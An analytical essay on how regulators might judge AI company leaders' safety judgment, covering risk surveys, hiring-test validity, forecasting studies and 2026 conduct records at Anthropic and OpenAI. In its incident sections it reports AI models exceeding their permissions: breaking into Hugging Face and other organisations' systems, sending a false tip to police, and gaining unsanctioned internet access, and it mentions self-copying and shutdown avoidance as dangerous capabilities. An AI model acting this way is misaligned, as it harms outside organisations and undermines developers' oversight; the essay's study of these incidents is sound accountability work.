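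Larger groups disagree even more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A regulator that wanted its accepted range to cover those answers would have to accept both leaders who see no risk and leaders who think catastrophe is more likely than not.

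Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. In their explanations, 18% of which mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. If so, their agreement isn't the neutral consensus a regulator needs.

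How a question is asked also affects the answer. In an experiment separate from the tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among tournament participants. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, found that researchers' answers were also sensitive to framing, so it asks similar questions in several ways.

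O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think it hides researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In mid-2024, they asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% gave answers about existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This is compatible with the 2023 results, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

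A regulator would also find it hard to decide whose opinions to count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Their ignorance may explain their lack of concern, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Selection can also favor optimists, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

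The definition of catastrophe can change how alarmed a forecaster seems. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years. A candidate who told a regulator "10%" could be an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which event and period the regulator meant.

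### What selection tests predict

Employers have a related problem, because they must choose people before seeing them do the job. Psychologists have compared selection methods by correlating candidates' scores with later or current job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores do not help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring methods remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Earlier estimates were too high because of a statistical adjustment. People who get a job usually differ less from one another than the people who applied, which makes a test look weaker than it is, so researchers adjusted its correlation with job performance upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested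 existing employees, most of whom had been hired by other methods, and for them the usual adjustment was much too large.

The revised figures below come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts each average into a probability, assuming scores and performance both follow bell curves.

| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Value exceeded in about nine settings out of ten | Chance that a candidate in the top half on the test is in the top half on the job |
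|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Situational judgment test | 0.26 | 0.11–0.13 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers by fixed rules. An integrity test is a questionnaire about honesty and reliability. In a situational judgment test, candidates are given a problem at work and identify the best response or say what they would do. On average, situational judgment tests predict job performance less well than structured interviews do, though their name makes them sound like the obvious choice for a regulator.

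The averages hide large differences between settings. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* notes that results for structured interviews vary widely, so a regulator could not assume that its own interview would reach 0.42. Critics have also argued that Sackett's team now adjusts too little, which would mean the true correlations are somewhat higher.

Judging by these results, fifteen years in the industry predicts almost nothing by itself, though it would reassure most reviewers. An informal conversation with an official predicts only a little better. Methods that sample the work itself tend to predict better than tests of general traits, so reviewers could ask candidates to describe a time when they stopped a project, or give them a simulated release decision with some of the safety results missing. The NRC did something like this when it watched Peach Bottom's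 new shift managers in simulator exercises.

But these studies tested predictions of overall job performance, not of how people handle rare disasters. For a chief executive, the two can conflict. A board might rate a leader highly for launching products quickly. Shareholders similarly gained before the financial crisis when expert bank boards took more risk. A test that predicted the board's rating could therefore select a leader who handles rare disasters badly.

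The evidence also doesn't cover senior AI leaders. To establish a correlation, researchers need many people in comparable jobs and a measure of how well each one did. Only a handful of people run frontier AI developers, their jobs differ, and the outcome that matters most, a catastrophe, may never occur during their careers. These leaders are also wealthy enough to hire coaches for any interview a regulator might design.

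### How many good candidates would fail

Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates have poor safety judgment, and reviewers use a test that flags 70% of them and clears 80% of the rest. The reviewers will flag 14 candidates with poor judgment and 16 with sound judgment. More than half of the 30 people they flag therefore have sound judgment, and 6 of the 70 they pass have poor judgment.

The proportion of candidates with poor judgment matters as much as the test's accuracy. If only 5 of the 100 had poor judgment, about 84% of those flagged would have sound judgment. Nobody knows the true proportion among AI executives.

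This imaginary test is also better than anything in the table. If judgment and test scores followed bell curves, the test would need a correlation of about 0.7 with true safety judgment. With the structured interview's average correlation of 0.42, reviewers who flagged 30 people would catch only about half of the 20 poor candidates and would wrongly flag 19 or 20 sound ones.

A stricter cut-off would catch more of the poor candidates and reject more of the sound ones. Suppose that by demanding a higher score, reviewers could catch 90% of the poor candidates but clear only half of the others. Which policy is best depends on how much worse it is to approve a poor candidate than to reject a sound one:

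| Policy | Sound candidates rejected | Poor candidates approved | Best if approving a poor candidate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 20 | Less than about 1.1 times as bad |
| Ordinary cut-off | 16 | 6 | About 1.1 to 6 times as bad |
| Strict cut-off | 40 | 2 | 6 to 20 times as bad |
| Reject everyone | 80 | 0 | More than 20 times as bad |

For example, the strict cut-off rejects 24 more sound candidates and 4 more poor ones, so it is worthwhile only if approving a poor candidate is at least 6 times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

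For a catastrophe that could kill thousands, a ratio above 20 seems easy to defend, and it would mean rejecting every candidate. But the company still needs a leader, so rejecting a candidate means either appointing another, who may be no better, or leaving the post empty while less accountable people make the decisions. The realistic comparison is therefore between the candidate and the likely replacement. A regulator using this test could reasonably reject a flagged candidate if it expected a better one to come forward.

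Rejecting a sound candidate can also increase the danger. The 16 sound people flagged at the ordinary cut-off might include some of the most careful leaders available, particularly if the test penalised unusual answers. With so few AI developers, a regulator might review only a few chief executives in a decade, too few to show whether its real error rates were close to 70% and 80%.

### Judging how people decide

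A defender of personal reviews can accept most of this and stop looking for a correct answer. Reviewers can check whether a leader looks for evidence against a plan, decides in advance what result would stop it, and changes course when new evidence arrives, even if they don't know the true chance of catastrophe. Reviewers who checked these habits would catch leader D in the earlier release example, who launched a model without asking anyone for an estimate. They would also let A and C pass, although those two leaders gave different weights to a catastrophe.

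The best available test of this idea comes from another project by the tournament's organisers. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it fairly likely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

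For eight weeks, both groups did much of what a process review would require. They read background material, discussed it online and by video, and looked for evidence that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter objected that the sceptics had left out the other side's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

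The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the project's arguments. The medians still differed by a factor of more than 150, so at least one must be badly wrong. Yet a reviewer who looked only at effort and openness to argument would have had little reason to fail either group.

The two groups' starting assumptions explained part of the difference. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, and trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. An examiner could not mark either assumption as a procedural mistake.

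The project gives more support to checking stopping conditions. Both groups said their views would depend partly on whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group found by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. People who disagree enormously about the risk can therefore agree on which evidence matters, and a reviewer could ask a candidate to name such evidence before a release. Learning the answer to one of the project's best questions would still close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, on average.

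Researchers can also partly measure how people update their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in mid-2025 and again about nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These figures show how much each group's average changed, but not whether it changed by the right amount. The superforecasters had started lower, so they may have learned faster or may have had more to correct. A leader who changed every estimate after each news story would look very responsive but still have poor judgment.

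The evidence for consulting other people is better. In the 2025 check of the tournament's forecasts, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, a large improvement. A leader who collects several independent estimates before a release probably has a better basis for the decision than one who trusts one brilliant adviser. A reviewer can use dated documents to check whether a leader collected such estimates, without having an opinion about extinction.

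A regulator can therefore set a minimum standard for how candidates make decisions. It could reasonably doubt a candidate who never seeks contrary evidence or cannot name any result that would delay a launch. But it would have little basis for deciding which of the candidates who meet that standard has the best judgment. No study appears to have scored executives on these habits and then tracked how they handled serious hazards.

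Participants in the forecasting projects also didn't face the pressure that executives do. They could raise an estimate from 1% to 5% without cancelling a product, disappointing investors or letting a competitor get ahead. Someone who conscientiously updates their estimates in a tournament may stop when doing so would cost a billion dollars. A reviewer can find out only from decisions in which the candidate had something to lose.

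## What conduct could show about an AI leader's judgment

In 2026 the leaders of AI developers made several decisions with a lot at stake. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, Anthropic delayed a new model, and OpenAI fired three of its safety staff. Decisions like these leave conduct evidence, meaning records of what a person decided, funded, delayed, ignored or corrected. A suitability reviewer could look for six kinds:

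| Kind of conduct | What it could show | Who holds the records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and delay decisions | How a leader weighs a hazard against a known cost | The developer, and sometimes governments and outside testers | A delay may have a commercial cause, and a lucky result can hide a careless release |
| Responses to internal warnings | Whether bad news reaches the leader and changes anything | The developer, its directors and the staff who gave the warning | A short list of warnings may mean that staff are afraid to give them |
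| Staff and computing power for safety | What a leader gives up for safety | The developer's finance and research managers | The developer decides which work counts as safety |
| Stopping conditions set in advance | Whether a leader keeps to a limit once it becomes expensive | The developer publishes some conditions but holds most of the test results | A lax or vague condition is easy to keep |
| Treatment of dissenters | Whether people can safely contradict the leader | The developer's personnel department and the dissenters | Confidentiality hides the reasons, and a dissenter may also have broken rules |
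| Correction after incidents | Whether a leader changes course when evidence changes | The developer, outside investigators and the people affected | A developer that searches harder finds more incidents |

### Decisions to release or delay

In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in a reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin by listing decisions that had cost it money. His examples included delaying a model called Mythos, adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse, and supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. Calvin's examples included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a weaker safety policy. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

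An expensive delay is better evidence than a good interview, because a leader who cared little about the hazard would have less reason to accept the cost. But delays can have other causes. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of his examples, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June followed a government request, so it is weak evidence of how cautious OpenAI's own leaders were.

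A reviewer would therefore need the documents that executives had when they decided: the test results, the safety staff's advice, the expected downsides of waiting, and the options they rejected. If no such documents exist, the leader may have decided without asking anyone for an estimate, as leader D did in the earlier release example.

To guard against outcome bias, the file should stop at the date of the decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the doctor's thinking more highly when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the patient had died, although the doctor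 knew the same things in both versions.

In other versions of the experiment, a good outcome made students rate the decision-maker as more competent, or made them more willing to let that person decide for them. A suitability reviewer has to make a similar judgment. When asked, students said outcomes should not count, but the outcomes influenced them anyway.

A regulator could guard against hindsight better than the students could. One group of officials could prepare a file that leaves out what happened after the decision, and a second group could judge the decision from that file. This would not work for a famous incident, because the second group would recognise it. The regulator could also choose past releases at random instead of starting from incidents, so that lucky gambles would get as much scrutiny as unlucky ones.

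### Right answers on weak evidence

A conclusion can also be right even when the evidence offered for it is poor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment is roughly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

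In October, the testing organisation METR published an assessment of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

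A suitability reviewer would want to know which of these reasons Anthropic's leaders relied on. If they went ahead because the models were too weak to do great harm, their reason was good but will stop applying as models improve. If they went ahead because they trusted the monitoring, their reason was worse, and they might make the same decision with a more dangerous model. METR's review can't show which reason they relied on, because METR assessed the company's argument and not what any executive believed.

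METR had already found a similar problem in a different part of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but it had since seen other evidence that the model could not automate research in key fields.

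METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk had been low. But METR thought Anthropic's models from July might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Because there were three reviews in six months, a reviewer could check what Anthropic's leaders did between them. Raising the misalignment rating counts somewhat in their favour, since a company seldom gains by announcing that its products have become riskier. But METR's main complaint in May was that the conclusion was firmer than the evidence justified, and that was still its main complaint about the misalignment section in October.

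### Warnings and money

The public record of 2026 contains much less about what staff told their leaders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists some lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case in which agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content.

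If nobody warned an executive about the gap, a reviewer couldn't fault them for ignoring a warning. But the reviewer could apply the idea of "abdication of knowledge" from the South Texas nuclear case and ask whether the executive had made anyone responsible for checking that the filters worked. The public doesn't know who had that job at Anthropic, or when any executive heard about the gap.

California's anonymous reporting channels should produce dated lists of staff concerns. A reviewer could pick a few serious warnings from these lists and trace what happened to each. Counting the concerns would be misleading, because a leader who welcomes bad news will probably have a longer list than one who punishes it. Some warnings will have been wrong, and a leader who acted on all of them might never release anything. A clear written reason for rejecting a warning should therefore count in the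 leader's favour, even if the warning later turned out to be right.

Leaders can fake concern about safety more easily than they can fake spending on it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Fortune, 2024) reported that the team never received that much and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. The refusals would be more useful to a reviewer than the promise, because each one should have a date, an amount and a person who said no.

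The share of a budget spent on safety is easier to manipulate. A model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell, so a developer can enlarge its safety budget by relabeling training it would have done anyway. A more informative measure would be how often the safety team gets the computing power it asks for, compared with the product teams. Developers don't publish figures that allow this comparison, so a regulator would have to demand them.

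### Stopping conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published framework for deciding which precautions its models need. Calvin complained that the third version abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Both men have a point. A company that stops alone may achieve little if its competitors carry on, and a leader who believes this has a legitimate reason to change the policy. But a stopping condition is supposed to bind leaders when stopping is expensive, and it can't do that if they are free to remove it. A reviewer would need to know when Anthropic's executives first discussed the change and how close they thought their models were to triggering the old commitment. If the models were far from triggering it, the change looks more like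 a considered revision.

METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold, but Anthropic didn't think they had, even though both had extensive confidential data. If specialists can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, a suitability reviewer can't say whether the leader respected it. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports, so a reviewer would have to work out which version applied to each decision. A condition would be much better evidence if an outsider could run the test and the developer had named the executive who must act on the result.

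### Treatment of dissenters

The year's best-documented dispute about dissent began on 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped the company investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

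OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, in violation of its policies. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He had been the technical contact for METR's independent investigation of the incident, so talking to METR was part of his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to.

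Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. Safety staff who talk to outsiders for work have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules, and a company that wants to remove a critic can usually find a rule the critic has broken. A regulator could read the investigation file and compare how OpenAI treated other employees who committed similar violations. It could also find out who made the decision and whether that person's work was being criticized. Korbak says he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, but this does not show who made the decision.

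Even a justified dismissal can frighten other people. The three wrote in a public letter that current employees were now "afraid to speak." A regulator may depend on people who speak up, as the NRC did when contract engineers exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. A reviewer could check whether staff raised fewer concerns after October, although the number might also fall because there was less to worry about.

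The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and METR became one of its embedded assessors in November, but the concern about access was better founded.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI developer, could see some of the records a suitability reviewer would need. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) traces the current arrangements to September, when the leaders of several AI companies called for pacing frontier AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step.

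On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the METR staff have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it could have vetoed METR's October review. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

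OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

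Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The terms of three of the arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Agreed parts of training, evaluation and internal use | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents |
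| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its right to publicly explain the limits on its work is essential. Transluce has a similar right. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. A suitability reviewer could learn more about OpenAI's management from that list than from many of the test results.

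The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Its members could not then easily claim ignorance of them, much as INPO's dated letters established what Peach Bottom's executives knew.

Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. A regulator with legal powers could demand the missing evidence, and should probably not rely on assessors to volunteer it, since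 their contracts may forbid that.

The assessors also have a different job from a suitability reviewer's. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception by models, and its published terms do not mention board minutes or executives' messages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, controls and norms as much as on its models, so assessors may learn a lot about how managers behave. But the most useful evidence for a suitability review would come later, when executives decide how to respond to an unwelcome finding.

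### Correction after incidents

METR's involvement had already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case, from January.

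Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company responded by notifying everyone affected and widening its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as before. The company found no other case of similar or worse severity.

Whoever ordered the wider search deserves credit. The company's monitoring seems weaker, because the January incident went undiscovered for seven months, although the company published that fact itself. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclosed would penalise those that searched most thoroughly. A fairer measure would be how long a developer takes to detect an incident and then to tell the people affected.

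By that measure Anthropic did poorly in another case. In October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from July, when a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". The company described the overall impact of the unintended actions as minimal, yet it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a stronger response than minimal impact would seem to require.

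Anthropic's leaders also changed their explanation of the earlier incidents. In a letter to Congress, the company said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet. It later backed away from that explanation, and its September assessment judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better, and has taken responsibility. This is one of the few corrections in the 2026 record that a reviewer could connect to a named executive, though it concerns what the company said more than how it ran its tests.

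A reviewer also has to ask whose decision led to an incident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access during a test, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic trained the model and is responsible for its tendencies, but AISI's staff decided to give it internet access.

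### A sample file: OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause is a good case for a sample review file because it was expensive and must have involved senior people.

It was also OpenAI's second pause in five weeks. On 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the company had announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described the September pause and the controls that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). From the public record, a reviewer could fill in this much:

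| Question | Public record | Still private |
|---|---|---|
| What did the leaders know? | A research model had gained limited internet access. In July OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published a detailed report on it in late August. | When each executive learned of the new problem, and how serious the safety staff thought it was |
| Who decided to pause? | OpenAI, as a company | Who proposed the pause, who objected, and whether the board took part |
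| What else could they have done? | OpenAI could presumably have stopped only the affected model, cut off internet access without pausing, or paused for longer. | Which options the executives discussed, and what they expected each one to cost |
| Why did they restart on 1 October? | The pause ended after eleven days. | Whether they had set conditions for restarting, and who confirmed that OpenAI had met them |
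| What changed? | Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. | How the controls perform in tests, who can give the halt order, and whether anyone has made exceptions |
| How does OpenAI approve models now? | It prepares safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and reviews each model before staff use it and again before release. | Who can overrule a negative review, and whether anyone has |

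On a favourable reading, OpenAI's leaders gave up eleven days of their most valuable work over an incident that they could have called minor, and then made lasting changes. On a less favourable reading, the August measures had been too narrow, and the leaders applied stricter controls only because of another incident. The record fits both readings, and the reviewer would need the evidence in the private column to choose between them.

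The file contains even less evidence about Altman himself. He might have ordered the pause within an hour, against the advice of colleagues who were worried about competitors. Or the safety staff might have asked for it repeatedly until he gave in. The first would be excellent evidence of acting under pressure and the second would be evidence against him, but the public record would be the same in both cases. A chief executive is accountable for either decision, but a reviewer can't infer from that how he thinks or what he would do at another company.

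Altman publicly pledged employee-level access, so that promise is easy to attribute to him. The public record doesn't show who later settled for narrower terms, or whether security staff, lawyers or Altman himself insisted on them. Leaders tend to make promises in their own names, while the decisions that carry them out appear under the company's name.

A regulator could fix part of this by requiring developers to keep a log of major safety decisions, naming who proposed, opposed and approved each one. EU bank supervisors can already use job descriptions and board minutes in a similar way after a bank breaks a rule. Executives who knew that a regulator might read the log would write it carefully, and some would have the real argument by phone, but the log would still show who approved each decision.

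### Personal conduct

A reviewer who can't tell which executive made a corporate decision might look instead at conduct that clearly belongs to one person. In *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (2015), Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith examined whether executives had committed offences in their private lives, including drink-driving and traffic offences, and whether they owned luxuries such as expensive cars, boats and houses.

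Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud, but those with expensive tastes were not. While a chief executive with expensive tastes was in charge, however, other insiders became more likely to commit fraud, and the firm was more likely to make serious unintentional accounting errors. The researchers attribute this to looser controls, citing signs such as weaker board monitoring.

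*Bank CEO materialism* (2018), by Robert Bushman and the same three researchers, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. It found that banks whose chief executives owned luxury goods had weaker risk management and more exposure to rare, very large losses (tail risk). The difference was larger during the financial crisis.

These results suggest that a leader's character, or the kind of company that hires such a leader, is related to how well the company controls risk. They don't show that the leader caused the weak controls, since a board that tolerates risk may also choose a flamboyant chief executive. The losses also fell mainly on shareholders, and nobody has tested whether a chief executive's owning a boat predicts harm to strangers from an AI model.

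Other private behaviour is related to risk appetite more than to judgment. Matthew Cain and Stephen McKeon found in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies* (2016) that companies run by chief executives with private pilot's licences had more debt, made more acquisitions and had more volatile share prices. But in *Pilot CEOs and Corporate Innovation* (2017), Jayanthi Sunder, Shyam Sunder and Jingjing Zhang found that such companies were also better at innovation. A regulator that rejected pilots would lose some of this innovation while reducing risk, and would learn little about whether those candidates notice hazards.

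In *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2017), Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau looked further back, at fatal natural disasters in the places where chief executives grew up. Those who had lived through disasters without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had seen the worst disasters were more conservative. Perhaps people who come through a disaster with little harm come to think danger is manageable, as RBS's executives seem to have done after their lucky purchase of NatWest. It would still be absurd to reject a candidate for having lived through a flood as a child.

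Even a real statistical link would be weak evidence about one person. Suppose 2% of chief executives preside over a major fraud, and a legal record triples the chance to 6%. A reviewer who rejected everyone with a record would be wrong about 94 of every 100 of them.

The nexus test from nuclear licensing would exclude most of this material, because a trait counts only if it bears on the licensed activity. A habit of ignoring the company's security rules would count, and so would lying to its directors. A reviewer could use a speeding fine or an expensive boat to justify, at most, a closer look at the controls the executive ran in earlier jobs.

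## Why testing for stated views is unreliable and dangerous

A candidate's opinion about AI risk seems clearly more relevant to running an AI developer than a pilot's licence or an expensive boat. It is also easy to find out, because the heads of these companies have given interviews, testified to legislatures and signed open letters about catastrophe, and a reviewer could ask them again.

Candidates can rehearse these stated views once approval depends on them, so their answers would reveal little about how they make decisions. Even if every candidate answered sincerely, a regulator that accepted only some answers would be enforcing an official opinion.

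### Answers that anyone can learn

Suppose again that 20 of 100 candidates have poor safety judgment. Before approval depends on the answer, 80% of the sound candidates and 30% of the poor ones would tell an interviewer that they worry about catastrophe. A reviewer who heard this could be 91% confident that the candidate was sound, up from 80%. Now suppose approval depends on the answer and 95% of each group gives it. The reviewer's confidence stays at 80%, so the question is useless. Four of the five candidates who won't give the answer are sound. They may be people who don't change what they say under pressure, which is close to a quality the review is meant to find.

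Psychologists see a milder version of this in ordinary hiring. In a 2006 meta-analysis of personality questionnaires, Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants rated themselves nearly half a standard deviation more conscientious than non-applicants did. A chief executive whose company was at stake would have more reason to slant the answers and better coaching on how to do it.

Public declarations by companies are also weak evidence of what they do. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement, signed by 181 chief executives, that companies should serve workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the companies that signed with their peers and found no evidence that the signatories treated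 these groups better, before or after signing. The signatories also broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers.

Other evidence favors the signatories, which were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also scored higher on a commercial rating of social and environmental performance, although such ratings rely heavily on companies' own reports. A signature may therefore carry a little information. But no chief executive had to sign to keep their job, and signatures would probably become less informative if a regulator began to reward them.

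AI companies have made promises specific enough to check. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading developers to accept eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

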